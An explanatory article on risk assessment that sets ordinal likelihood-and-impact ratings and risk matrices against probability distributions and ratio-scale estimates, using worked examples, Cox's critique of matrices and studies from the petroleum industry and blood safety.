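# Probability distributions and ratio scales in place of point ratings in risk assessment

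## What do risk ratings express, and what are the alternatives?

Risk assessment means working out what could go wrong, how likely it is and how much harm it would do, so that somebody can decide what to do about it. Many organisations do this with ratings. People who know the business score each risk for likelihood and impact, often from 1 to 5, and look up the pair of scores in a coloured table. Insurers and nuclear engineers have long estimated likelihood and impact in real units instead, such as chances per year, dollars or deaths, and stated how unsure they are of each estimate.

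### One risk recorded twice

A hypothetical hospital group might rate the risk of losing its patient-records system for more than a day as "likelihood 3, impact 4" in its risk register. It might instead record "a 10% chance per year; if it happens, a loss of $0.5m to $8m". The loss range is a 90% interval, meaning the assessor believes it has a 90% chance of containing the actual loss.

Likelihood is how probable the event is within some period, or how often it happens, and impact is the size of the harm when it does. These names vary. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists severity, magnitude, harm and consequence for impact, and exposure, vulnerability and frequency for likelihood. The 3 and the 4 are point ratings, which are single scores with no statement of how uncertain they are. A risk matrix is a table that converts a likelihood rating and an impact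 rating into a risk level, often shown by colour. Ratings are on an ordinal scale, where only the order of the values has meaning. Dollars and chances per year are on a ratio scale, which has a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one value is twice another.

The range of losses summarizes a probability distribution, which gives the probability of each possible value of an uncertain quantity. A percentile is a value that the quantity has a given chance of not exceeding. Here $0.5m is the 5th percentile and $8m the 95th, leaving a 5% chance of a loss below the range and a 5% chance of one above it. The median is the 50th percentile, and the mean is the average of all possible values, each weighted by its probability. If the hospital's losses follow a lognormal distribution, a common choice for amounts that cannot fall below zero and are occasionally very large, the median is $2m and the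 mean about $2.85m, because the rare huge losses raise the mean. Expected loss is the mean of the possible losses. For one year, counting at most one failure, it is 10% of $2.85m, or about $285,000.

With these figures the hospital can do two calculations that it couldn't do with ratings of 3 and 4. First, it can check whether a standby system is worth buying. If the system costs $100,000 a year and would halve the chance of a failure, it would save about $143,000 a year on average (half of $285,000), which is more than it costs. Second, the treasurer can work out that a loss above $8m has a one in 200 chance of happening each year (5% of 10%), and can compare that with the hospital's reserves.

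Some rating scales define their categories as numerical ranges, but these can be too wide to support a decision. If likelihood 3 means 5% to 20% per year and impact 4 means $1m to $10m, the expected loss could be anywhere from $50,000 to $2m a year. Halving the likelihood would save between $25,000 and $1m a year, too wide a range to settle whether to buy the standby. The ranges are also the same for every risk in a category, whatever the assessor knows. As Krisper points out, assessors can't record that their uncertainty spans several categories or that their estimate is much narrower than one. The hospital's risk gets a 4 for impact even though its interval starts at $0.5m, below that category's minimum. A risk with a loss of $1.5m to $2.7m would also get a 4, although its assessor knows far more about it.

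The two kinds of entry lead to different procedures. Krisper divides a ratings exercise into five phases: choosing the factors, rating them, combining the ratings, ranking the results, and deciding which risks to reduce. In the quantitative version, assessors estimate a plausible range for each factor, and a computer combines the ranges by Monte Carlo simulation, repeatedly sampling at random from the input distributions to find the distribution of the result. Managers then compare that distribution with the losses they are willing to tolerate.

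### Frequency and probability

"A 10% chance per year" can mean that one in ten hospitals of this sort has such a failure each year, or it can express how confident the assessor is that this hospital will have one next year. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, call the first a frequency, which is the outcome of repeated trials, even if the trials take place only in a thought experiment. They call the second a probability, which is a number for a state of knowledge.

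Kaplan and Garrick used frequency to define probability. If a blindfolded person draws a coupon from a well-mixed basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000, everyone has some degree of confidence that the number will be 632 or lower. Kaplan and Garrick define "probability 0.632" as that degree of confidence. Anyone can then use the number to express the same confidence about a horse race or any other event that happens only once.

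This matters most for rare events, where assessors have few records to count. Kaplan and Garrick think probability, in their sense, is the tool for handling a lack of data, though people often give that lack as a reason not to use it. One objection is that such numbers are mere opinion, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does describe "subjective risk" as a more ambiguous notion than the frequentist kind. Kaplan and Garrick reply, following the probability theorist E. T. Jaynes, that two ideal reasoners with the same total background knowledge must assign the same probability. Real assessors can aim at this standard, but they rarely share all their background knowledge, so their numbers can differ without anyone having made a mistake.

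An assessor can also be unsure of a frequency and put probabilities on its possible values. Suppose someone at the hospital gives a one-third chance that the system fails in 20% of years and a two-thirds chance that it fails in 5% of years. The probability of a failure next year is then ⅓ × 20% + ⅔ × 5% = 10%. In general, if φ is the frequency and p(φ) the probability density that the assessor gives to each value of it, the probability of the event on the next trial is

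P = ∫ φ p(φ) dφ.

An assessor who is unsure of the failure frequency and a colleague who is certain it is 10% could both give 10% as the probability of failure next year. After five years without a failure, the unsure assessor would lower that figure to about 7.6%, while the colleague would still say 10%. In *The Words of Risk Analysis*, Kaplan (1997) calls a probability distribution over possible frequencies "probability of frequency" and considers it the most general and useful way to express likelihood, ahead of a bare frequency or a bare probability.

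### Risk as a set of triplets

For Kaplan and Garrick, to ask about a risk is to ask three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? An answer is a triplet (s, p, x) of a scenario, its probability and its consequence, and the risk is the whole list of answers:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N.

Each scenario is really a category. "Pipe break", for instance, takes in breaks of many sizes. The categories have to be mutually exclusive, so that no event counts twice. Here is a company with three of them, sorted by the size of the loss:

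| Scenario | Probability per year | Loss | Chance of losing at least this much | Contribution to expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | $1m | 13.5% | $0.10m |
| B | 3% | $5m | 3.5% | $0.15m |
| C | 0.5% | $50m | 0.5% | $0.25m |

The fourth column is the running total of the probabilities, starting from the bottom row. Plotted against the loss, it forms a staircase: 13.5% up to $1m, then 3.5% up to $5m, then 0.5% up to $50m, and zero beyond. Because each category covers a range of damages, Kaplan and Garrick draw their risk curve as a smooth line through the steps. For financial losses, this is now usually called a loss exceedance curve, and it gives the probability that losses in a period will exceed each amount.

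The expected loss is $0.5m a year, and half of it comes from the scenario with a chance of one in 200. No single year costs $0.5m. In 86.5% of years the company loses nothing, so the median loss is zero; the 95th percentile is $1m and the 99th is $5m. If the scenarios were independent instead of mutually exclusive, more than one could occur in the same year. The chance of any loss would fall from 13.5% to 13.1%, and the worst year would cost $56m, but the expected loss would still be $0.5m.

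A list of scenarios can omit accidents that its writers did not imagine. Critics had raised this objection to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), a large assessment of accident risks at American nuclear plants. They argued that a finite list cannot cover an endless number of possible accidents, and that the ones to fear are those nobody thought of. Kaplan and Garrick concede the point and add a category, "other", for everything not on the list. Its probability has to fit the evidence that no such event has happened in all the years of experience so far. This record limits how often an unforeseen accident can occur, but it gives an assessor almost no information about how bad the accident would be.

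### A product or a curve?

When the Society for Risk Analysis was new, it set up a committee to define "risk". Kaplan recalls that the committee worked for four years and then gave up, advising authors to choose their own definition and explain it. Aven (2010) lists several definitions still in use, including the expected loss, the combination of an event's probability and its consequences, and the triplet.

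Kaplan and Garrick object to the common definition of risk as "probability times consequence" and prefer "probability and consequence". Multiplying can give a rare catastrophe the same value as a frequent nuisance. Added up over several scenarios, the products give the expected loss, which is the mean of the risk curve. Kaplan and Garrick hold that the risk is the curve itself. For example, the company in the table has an expected loss of $0.5m a year, and so does a company whose only risk is a 50% chance each year of losing $1m. If each has $10m to draw on, the second company can cover its losses in any year, but the first has a one in 200 chance each year, or about 5% over a decade, of losing five times that amount.

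The reactor study contains both views. Its technical definition of risk is the frequency of events times the consequences per event. For road accidents in 1971, that meant 15 million accidents with one death in every 300, or about 50,000 deaths a year. The study also compares an accident that kills one person every year with one that kills 10,000 people once in 10,000 years. Both average one death a year, but according to the study, society generally views the single large disaster less favourably.

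Krisper wants to abolish ratings but accepts risk = impact × probability if both terms are distributions or on ratio scales, because the product then meets the conditions that Artzner and colleagues set in 1999 for a well-behaved measure of risk. For example, doubling every loss should double the measure, and a greater risk should never get a lower number, but scores from a risk matrix can break both rules.

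The two positions are closer than their formulas make them look. Krisper's procedure multiplies inside the simulation and produces a loss exceedance curve, which preserves the spread of results. Kaplan and Garrick allow an analyst to reduce a curve to one number by weighting each loss by how bad the decision-maker would find it, though they warn that this discards a great deal of information. Whether one number is enough depends on the decision. Expected loss is a sensible measure for an organisation that can absorb the worst loss on its list and faces many separate risks, since good and bad years roughly even out. An organisation that one event could ruin has to look at the end of the curve that shows the largest losses.

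Curves don't always rank two risks either. The company with the 50% risk is more likely to lose $1m, and the company in the table is more likely to lose $5m, so their curves cross and neither risk is greater overall. If two designs for a plant had curves that crossed, Kaplan and Garrick would show the buyer both curves and the difference in price, and ask whether the preferred design is worth the extra money. Aven (2012), in *The risk concept*, found that the field had moved over the previous 15 to 20 years from narrow perspectives based on probabilities towards ones that stress events, consequences and uncertainties, but that expected values still had a strong influence.

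### From the reactor study to the case against ratings

The best-known early risk curves come from the 1975 reactor study, which Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed. It took 60 people three years and cost about $4m. No commercial plant in the United States had yet had an accident with a significant release of radioactivity, so the team estimated the probability of one from the failure rates of components and people. The resulting charts compared the frequency of deadly accidents at 100 reactors with that of air crashes, dam failures and earthquakes that killed as many people. Notes under the charts put the uncertainty of the nuclear estimates at a factor of four either way for consequences and five either way for probabilities. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes the study as the first full-scope use of probabilistic risk assessment. According to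 the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, fierce criticism led the Commission to partly reject it in 1979. Kaplan and Garrick published their general definition in 1981, in the first issue of the journal *Risk Analysis*.

Ratings spread during the same decades. The US Department of Defense included a matrix of five rows by four columns in its 1984 system safety standard, and similar tables are now common in aviation, pharmaceuticals and cybersecurity. Krisper credits Anthony Cox, a risk analyst, with starting the opposition to risk matrices. Cox's article *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) showed that a matrix can give the higher rating to the smaller risk and can, under some conditions, do worse than random choice. Hubbard (2009) made the case to managers more bluntly in *The Failure of Risk Management*, writing that some methods used for very important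 problems were "no better than astrology". In *Book Review on The Failure of Risk Management* (2010), published in *Risk Analysis*, MacKenzie found the book's argument for probabilistic analysis by Monte Carlo simulation convincing. Krisper (2021) collects 24 problems from this literature.

Some of these critics had a stake in quantitative methods. Hubbard had developed his own in 1994, and Krisper's research group was building a quantitative tool for security risks. Their stake doesn't affect Cox's proofs, which anyone can check, but it is a reason to want independent evidence for the further claim that organisations decide better once they give up ratings. Both Hubbard and Krisper acknowledge that quantification has limits. Hubbard has a chapter on the common errors of quantitative modellers, and Krisper grants that several of the 24 problems affect quantitative methods as well as ratings,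 including overlooked factors and the years that may pass before events show whether an assessment was any good.

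## Can likelihood and impact ratings be multiplied?

Many organisations multiply the two ratings to get a single score for each risk. On scales of 1 to 5, risk A, with likelihood 2 and impact 4, scores 8. Risk B, with 3 for both, scores 9 and ranks higher. If the organisation renumbers its five levels as 1, 2, 3, 10 and 20, the levels keep their order and meanings. But A's score becomes 2 × 10 = 20 while B's stays at 9, so A now ranks higher although neither risk has changed.

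### Stevens's scales and the test of invariance

The usual explanation of this problem comes from psychology. A 19-member committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science debated for seven years whether human sensation can be measured, and ended as divided as it began. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) argued that the members were really disagreeing about what "measurement" means. He distinguished four types of scale by how the numbers can be changed without losing the information in them.

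| Scale | What the numbers express | Permitted changes | Example | Statistics it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Same or different | Any swap of labels | Football shirt numbers | Counts, most common value |
| Ordinal | Order | Anything that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals | Median, percentiles |
| Interval | Size of differences | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | Temperature in Celsius | Mean, standard deviation |
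| Ratio | Ratios, with a true zero | Multiplying by a positive constant | Length, weight | Standard deviation as a share of the mean |

Under Stevens's invariance test, a statistic should give the same answer after every permitted change to the numbers. *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement* (Hand, 1996) explains the test's appeal. If several sets of numbers are equally legitimate and a conclusion depends on which set the analyst picks, something is wrong with the conclusion.

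The ranking of A and B by their products fails this test. Adding the ratings fails too, since A and B tie at 6 on the original numbers, but A scores 12 and B scores 6 on the new ones. Krisper points out that multiplying causes a further problem when the scale starts at 0, because a risk at the lowest level of likelihood then scores 0, however terrible its impact.

If one risk is rated higher than another on one scale and at least as high on the other, its product is larger whatever positive numbers the levels are given, as long as higher levels get higher numbers. In a table of five rows and five columns, this is true of 200 of the 300 pairs of different cells. Managers most need a score for the other 100 pairs, where one risk is more likely and the other would do more harm, but renumbering the two scales separately can give either risk the larger product.

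Expected losses pass the test because changing the currency multiplies them all by the same number, which preserves their order and ratios. A 10% chance of losing $2m has an expected loss of $200,000, and a 5% chance of losing $5m has one of $250,000. At €0.90 to the dollar, these become €180,000 and €225,000, and the larger is still 1.25 times the smaller.

Krisper lists probability as an example of a ratio scale, but probability is stricter because its unit is fixed. Certainty is always 1, and doubling every probability would turn 60% into 120%. Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, note that percentages, which have a limit at both ends, have no obvious place among Stevens's four types. Probabilities can still be multiplied by losses to calculate expected loss, because a stricter scale permits fewer changes to its values. A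 frequency such as events per year is an ordinary ratio scale, since an analyst can restate it per month.

Wall (2011) states in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* that a product of scores is meaningful only if the likelihood score equals the probability and the impact score equals the value the decision-maker places on the outcome. If four impact levels are numbered from 1 to 4, "catastrophic" (4) scores only a third higher than "serious" (3), but a manager may consider it five times as bad. Weights don't help unless somebody can justify them. A US Army matrix that Wall reproduces adds 0.4 times the likelihood score to 0.6 times the impact score, with no explanation of either weight.

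### Adding ranks on logarithmic levels

There is one case in which arithmetic on ranks is sound. Suppose the five likelihood levels stand for 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10% a year, and the five impact levels for $1,000, $10,000, $100,000, $1m and $10m. Every step multiplies the value by ten, so the rank is a logarithm plus a constant, and adding logarithms amounts to multiplying the quantities themselves. For likelihood rank i and impact rank j,

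expected loss in dollars = 10ⁱ⁻⁶ × 10ʲ⁺² = 10ⁱ⁺ʲ⁻⁴.

The ranks for risk A add up to 6, as do those for risk B, and both risks have an expected loss of $100. Multiplying the ranks on these scales gives wrong answers. A risk with likelihood 1 and impact 5 scores 5 and has an expected loss of $100, while one with likelihood 2 and impact 3 scores 6 but has an expected loss of $10.

Adding likelihood and impact ratings works only if a step multiplies the value by the same factor on both scales. The totals are still approximate when each level covers a range. If every level spans a factor of ten, two risks with the same total can differ by a factor of nearly 100 in likelihood times impact.

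Under ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, engineers rate a hazard for severity, exposure and controllability and add the ranks. Krisper describes the scales as logarithmic. A total of 6 or less puts the hazard in the lowest class, and each further point up to 10 moves it up a class. Krisper still objects that arithmetic on ranks has no mathematical foundation. That objection is too broad for levels separated by equal logarithmic steps, but it is fair to ask whether the steps are equal. One exposure level covers situations that occur a few times a year for most drivers, and the next covers those that occur once a month or more for an average driver. Krisper can't tell where the border between them lies.

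Failure mode and effects analysis, a common engineering method, is harder to defend. It multiplies a severity rank from 1 to 10 by ranks for other factors, even though the severity ranks are ordered categories, running from annoyances through failures of secondary and primary functions to safety failures.

### Objections to Stevens's rules

Many statisticians have rejected Stevens's limits on arithmetic, and Stevens himself was less strict than some later textbooks. In his 1946 article, he conceded that psychologists often average ordinal data and get fruitful results, but added that such averages are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal.

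Velleman and Wilkinson argue that data do not have a fixed scale type, because the type depends on the question. At one reception, the organisers handed out raffle tickets numbered in order of arrival, and ticket 126 won. A guest was right to treat the number as a label when she compared it with her own ticket, and as a count when she looked around and remarked that there didn't seem to be 126 people there. Velleman and Wilkinson also cite the statistician John Tukey, who warned that measurements with small calibration errors lose much of their information if analysts treat them only as ranks.

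These are good reasons not to ban arithmetic on ratings, but they don't justify ranking B above A. People usually use a risk score to find out which risk will cost more, and that depends on the real distances between the levels. Multiplying the ratings puts B first because it treats likelihood 3 as 1.5 times likelihood 2, and impact 4 as only 1.33 times impact 3. If impact 4 really means ten times the loss, A is the larger risk unless likelihood 3 is at least ten times likelihood 2. Velleman and Wilkinson themselves advise analysts who have reached a conclusion to check whether the data could plausibly have the scale that the conclusion requires.

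Hand traces much of the dispute to two aims of measurement. Representational measurement is meant to mirror the relations among the things measured, while operational measurement is meant to predict, which can be done well without understanding the mechanism. Someone could defend multiplying ratings on operational grounds, as a rule of thumb that happens to pick out the risks that lead to large losses, but they would need to compare past scores with later losses. In 2008, Cox found little research that rigorously tested whether risk matrices improve decisions.

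### Range compression and rank reversal

Giving every category exact numerical limits makes clear what the levels mean, but two faults remain. In range compression, risks of very different sizes get the same rating. In rank reversal, which Krisper calls risk inversion, a smaller risk gets a higher rating than a larger one.

Cox illustrated rank reversal by rating two fuel leaks under the US military's system safety standard. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills 10 pounds once a week. Both arguably belong in the top frequency category. A one-ounce spill has negligible severity, so the first leak is a medium risk, while a 10-pound spill is marginal or critical, so the second is a high risk. But the first leak spills 840 ounces a week, or 52.5 pounds, over five times as much as the second. The reversal comes from range compression in the frequency scale, whose top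 category covers both one spill a week and 840, whereas the severity scale distinguishes one ounce from 160. The comparison assumes that harm depends on the total weight of fuel, which may not hold if one large spill does damage that many small ones don't.

Krisper compares a car that leaks half a litre of oil every week with a plane that leaks 100 litres every six months. On four-level scales, the car scores 2 for impact and 3 for frequency, and the plane scores 4 and 1. Multiplying the ratings gives the car 6 and the plane 4, even though the plane leaks more oil. Krisper puts the leakage at about 100 litres a year for the car and 200 for the plane, but half a litre a week is only 26 litres a year, so the plane leaks nearly eight times as much as the car rather than twice as much.

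According to Cox, typical matrices may correctly and unambiguously compare less than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Many of the other pairs tie, and in many more the higher rating probably belongs to the larger risk, but this isn't guaranteed.

### When a coin toss does better

Cox's most alarming result concerns risks whose frequency and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that worse events tend to be rarer. In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (2015), Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu expect this pattern in many and perhaps most uses of matrices, because risk managers have worked to make serious harm rare.

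The simplest demonstration uses a table with two rows and two columns. Frequency and severity each run from 0 to 1 and are split into low and high at 0.5. A risk is high if both values exceed 0.5, medium if only one does, and low if neither does. When the two values are independent and every value is equally likely, the table ranks risks fairly well. A random medium risk has a larger product of frequency and severity than a random low one about 83% of the time.

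Now suppose that

frequency = 0.75 − severity.

No risk can be high, because the two values add up to only 0.75. The product is severity × (0.75 − severity), which peaks at about 0.141 when both values are 0.375 and falls on either side. Low risks have a severity from 0.25 to 0.5, so their products are at least 0.125, the product at both ends of that range (0.25 × 0.5). Medium risks have severities outside this range, so their products are all below 0.125.

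| Severity | Frequency | Product | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |
| 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.110 | Medium |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.125 | Low |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.141 | Low |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 | Low |
| 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.090 | Medium |
| 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.035 | Medium |

Anyone who uses this table to judge whether a medium or a low risk is larger will be wrong every time, while a coin toss would be right half the time. If all severities from 0 to 0.75 are equally common, the low risks are on average nearly twice as large as the medium ones.

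Negative correlation does not always cause this failure. With frequency = 1.25 − severity, the correlation is just as strong, but the product peaks in the high cell instead of the low one. All the risks are then medium or high, and every high risk has a larger product than every medium one. An organisation that suspects a negative correlation therefore has to check where its risks lie in the table to tell whether the ratings are misleading.

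### Cox's conditions for a consistent matrix

Cox also proposed three conditions that a matrix coloured green, yellow and red must meet to be useful. Weak consistency means that every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green one. Betweenness means that a small rise in likelihood and impact can't move a risk from green to red without crossing a cell of another colour. Consistent colouring means that risks of equal size get the same colour. No matrix can fully meet this last condition, because risks of equal size lie along a curve (likelihood × impact = constant) and the cells have straight edges, so Cox requires it only for red and green cells.

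These modest conditions leave very little freedom in colouring the matrix. Eight to Late's blog post *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* goes through the argument step by step. A red cell can't share an edge with a green one. If it did, the curve of equal risk through the middle of that edge would slope down across both cells, so part of the green cell would lie above the curve and part of the red cell below it. A red cell also can't be in the left-hand column or the bottom row, because the cells there contain risks close to zero.

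Together, the three conditions require the entire left column and bottom row to be green and allow no red in the second column or the second row from the bottom. A three-by-three table then has only one possible colouring, with five green cells, three yellow and one red. A four-by-four table also has only one, with seven green cells, five yellow and four red. Krisper counts two possible colourings for a five-by-five table.

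In a five-by-five table with equal steps, the bottom row covers every likelihood from zero to 20%, so a catastrophe with a 19% chance has to be green. Few safety managers would be happy with that. The equal steps are as much at fault as the conditions. Vatanpour and colleagues report that Levine, another critic, recommended logarithmic scales to remedy range compression, and these would also help here. If the bottom row runs from 0.01% to 0.1%, it does not extend to zero, and Cox's reason for keeping red cells out of it no longer applies. The reason still applies if the lowest category is "below 0.1%", because that category includes likelihoods arbitrarily close to zero.

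### Thirty papers from the petroleum industry

Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel examined how engineers who recommend matrices build them. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* summarises their work for members of the Society of Petroleum Engineers. They searched an industry database for "risk matrix" and "risk matrices" and found 527 papers. They kept those from 2000 or later that both promoted matrices as best practice and showed one, then removed repeated examples, which left 30. In most of these, some red cells stood for smaller risks than some yellow cells.

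The papers differed even in the direction of their scales. In 25 of them a higher score meant a greater likelihood or a worse consequence, and in five it meant the opposite. This choice can change how risks rank. If risk A has likelihood 2 and impact 4 on ascending scales from 1 to 5, and risk B has 3 for both, their products are 8 and 9, so B ranks first. On descending scales from 5 to 1, A's ratings become 4 and 2, and B's stay the same. The products are still 8 and 9, but a lower number now means a greater risk, so A ranks first.

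Thomas and colleagues then tested how much the ranking depends on the category limits. They kept the lowest category fixed and used a multiplier to widen or narrow the others. Except where the consequence scores ascended, the order of the risks changed with the multiplier, and a small change in the limits could produce a large change in priorities. Wall found similar instability when applying three sets of category limits to one simulated distribution of earthquake costs over 20 years. The risk fell in different cells under different sets, and no set placed it unambiguously in one cell.

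Another measure in the review is the lie factor, which compares the differences a graphic shows with the differences in the data. A matrix distorts the differences in the data more in some parts of the table than in others. For example, in one scheme that JPT describes, a loss of $5m to $20m scores 5 and any larger loss scores 6. The top score would cover both a loss just over $20m and one of $50 billion, roughly what BP lost from the Macondo oil well blowout. Thomas and colleagues wanted to calculate an average lie factor for each published matrix, but none of the 30 papers gave enough numbers.

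Thomas and colleagues chose these papers because the papers promoted matrices, so the review shows what advocates in the industry considered good practice, but not how often using a matrix led a company to a worse decision. They found no published study in which matrices improved decisions, and they put the burden of proof on those who recommend them. *The risk of using risk matrices* (2013), a master's thesis in petroleum engineering that also reviews 30 such papers, goes further and concludes that nobody can overcome the problems because they are inherent in the structure of a matrix.

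### Twelve infections in donated blood

Vatanpour and colleagues tested whether Cox's worst case occurs with real risks, using 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit. For most of these, Canadian public health reports from 1987 to 1996 gave the frequency among blood donors. The team judged the severity of each infection on a scale from 10 to 100,000, sorted frequency and severity into categories that rise by factors of ten, and placed the infections in a coloured matrix. The correlation between the frequency and severity rankings was −0.81, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders, so the data met Cox's condition.

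The matrix still put the infections in the right order. Epstein-Barr virus, rated medium, had a frequency times severity of 90, while the largest risk rated low, TT virus, had 3. But range compression was severe, since the low category included risks from 0.003 to 3, a 1,000-fold spread.

The team found no reversal among the 12 infections, so they fitted a curve to the data and generated four hypothetical infections in a range of frequencies where they had no observations. Two of these, with risks of 0.21 and 0.50, were rated medium. TT virus was still rated low, although its risk was higher, at 3 on the observed figures and 10 on the fitted curve. Vatanpour and colleagues regard this as a limited confirmation of Cox's concern. It shows that a reversal was possible in their matrix, but not that any of the 12 real infections had the wrong priority.

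Their data also allow a direct comparison of adding and multiplying. For half of the infections, the table gives frequency ratings from 1 to 6 and severity ratings from 1 to 5.

| Infection | Frequency × severity | Frequency level | Severity level | Levels added | Levels multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein-Barr virus | 90 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 12 |
| TT virus | 3 | 6 | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| SEN virus | 0.2 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
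| HIV | 0.1 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Hepatitis B | 0.01 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Bacterial contamination | 0.0026 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Multiplying the levels ranks hepatitis B above HIV, although on these figures hepatitis B's risk is a tenth of HIV's. It also ties hepatitis B with TT virus, whose risk is 300 times that of hepatitis B. Adding the levels never ranks a smaller risk above a larger one, for these six or for the other six. It gives TT virus a 7 and both hypothetical medium infections a 6, so the reversal came from the choice of colours, not the categories. The test favoured adding, because the team gave every severity as an exact power of ten and only the frequencies could vary within a cell. With real severities, the risks for some neighbouring totals would overlap.

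Vatanpour and colleagues do not want organisations to abandon matrices. They value the discussion that building one can start among staff about what might go wrong, and they know of no workable replacement when nobody has prior knowledge of a risk's frequency or severity. They want users to consider whether frequency and severity are likely to be negatively correlated, to compare the ratings with any available data, and never to base a decision on the matrix alone. They point to drinking-water plans in Alberta as a practical model. Planners there assign numerical values to frequency and consequence and multiply them to place each risk in the matrix. This probably avoids results that are worse than random, if the values are sound.

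A matrix can also work without any arithmetic on the ratings. Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, propose one for weather warnings at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology. They start from a flaw in matrices whose severity categories are mutually exclusive. If a yellow warning requires at least a 10% chance of any single category, a forecast with an 11% chance of moderate rain and no chance of anything worse produces a yellow warning. A forecast with a 9% chance each of moderate, severe and extreme rain produces no warning, even though it gives a 27% chance of rain that is at least moderate.

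Taggart and Wilke use overlapping categories instead: moderate or worse, severe or worse, and extreme. The forecaster picks a likelihood level for each, and the public gets the highest warning among the selected cells. The forecast that gave each separate category a 9% chance now gives the overlapping ones 27%, 18% and 9%, which produces at least a yellow warning. Since the method uses only the order of the levels, renumbering them can't change a warning, and the warning level can never fall when the likelihood or severity of the hazard rises. The method requires the forecaster to start with numerical probabilities for several amounts of rain, which a single pair of ratings can't supply.

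## When does leaving out uncertainty lead to a worse decision?

Suppose category 3 on a company's impact scale covers losses from $100,000 to $1m. One assessor thinks a warehouse fire would cost between $300,000 and $400,000. Another can say only that a data breach would cost between $50,000 and $5m. Both record a 3. Anyone who reads the risk register later will assume a loss between $100,000 and $1m in each case, which is far too wide a range for the fire and far too narrow for the breach.

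As with the hospital's impact rating of 4, the rating reflects the width of the category instead of the assessor's own uncertainty. Krisper points out that nobody can recover the original range afterwards, and that combining the ratings adds further error. Managers who see the score can't tell whether the assessor was confident or baffled.

A single dollar figure also leaves out uncertainty. If the assessors write "$350,000" and "$500,000", analysts can at least do arithmetic with the figures, but a reader can't tell that the second could be wrong by a factor of ten, and a spreadsheet will treat both as exact.

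Leaving out uncertainty matters only if knowing it would change what somebody does, and often it wouldn't. If a breach is almost certain and $20,000 of encryption would prevent it, a company should buy the encryption whether the loss would be $50,000 or $5m.

### How calculations with best guesses go wrong

Relying on a best guess can lead to a worse decision when the loss doesn't rise in proportion to the uncertain quantity. Suppose a computer outage will last either one hour or nine, with equal chance, and its cost in thousands of dollars is the square of its length in hours, because the backlog grows. The average length is five hours, and a five-hour outage costs $25,000. But the two possible costs are $1,000 and $81,000, which average $41,000. Paying $30,000 to prevent the outage looks like a waste if you consider only the five-hour estimate, but it saves $11,000 on average.

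This is an example of Jensen's inequality. If the graph of a loss function f curves upwards, then

E[f(x)] ≥ f(E[x]),

where E stands for the mean. When f is the square, the gap between the two sides is the variance of x, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Here both possible lengths are 4 hours from the mean, so the variance is 16, which accounts for the missing $16,000. Krisper's example of a curved risk is driving speed. People perceive the danger as rising in a straight line, but it rises with the square of the speed or even faster.

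If the graph curves downwards, the inequality reverses and the best guess is too high. Suppose a company's insurance covers everything above the first $5m of a loss, and the loss is equally likely to be $1m or $9m. The company will pay either $1m or $5m, an average of $3m, and the insurer will pay an average of $2m. Using only the average loss of $5m, one would estimate that the company pays $5m and the insurer nothing. Sam Savage, who wrote a popular book about such mistakes in 2009, called them "the flaw of averages".

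Averages also fail when an analyst multiplies two quantities that rise and fall together. Suppose a company has four accidents costing $3m each in a bad year, and one accident costing $1m in a good year, and that the two kinds of year are equally common. It has 2.5 accidents a year on average, and the average of the two costs is $2m, which suggests a yearly loss of $5m. But bad years cost $12m and good years $1m, so the true average is $6.5m. In general, for a number of events N and a loss per event L,

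E[N × L] = E[N] × E[L] + Cov(N, L).

The last term, 1.5 × $1m = $1.5m, is the covariance, the mean of the product of the two quantities' distances from their own means. If the expensive accidents happened in the quiet years instead, the covariance would be −$1.5m and the average loss only $3.5m. Krisper considers neglected correlation one of the most overlooked problems of risk matrices, and notes that analysts can correct for it only if they have quantities on ratio scales. But ratio scales alone aren't enough. The $5m estimate is in dollars and is still wrong because the analyst left out the dependence.

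Even a correct expected loss doesn't show whether a company could lose enough to go bankrupt. The company with three loss scenarios and the company with a 50% chance of losing $1m both have an expected loss of $0.5m a year, but only the first could lose more than its $10m in a single year. If bankruptcy does harm beyond the money lost, such as putting the staff out of work, the first company is in a worse position.

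### The expected value of including uncertainty

Max Henrion, a decision analyst, introduced a measure of what such mistakes cost in a doctoral thesis in 1982. The expected value of including uncertainty, or EVIU, is the average gain from a decision that takes uncertainty into account over one that treats best guesses as certain. Let L(d, x) be the loss from decision d when the uncertain quantity turns out to be x. Someone who ignores uncertainty picks the decision d₀ that minimises the loss at the best guess for x. Someone who includes it picks the decision d* that minimises the mean loss over all possible values of x. Then

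EVIU = E[L(d₀, x)] − E[L(d*, x)].

Morgan and Henrion (2012) connect the idea in their title, *The Value of Knowing How Little You Know*, with Socrates, who claimed to be wise only in recognising the extent of human ignorance. They think people find this easier to admire than to remember when making practical decisions, and they present decision analysis as a way to act on it.

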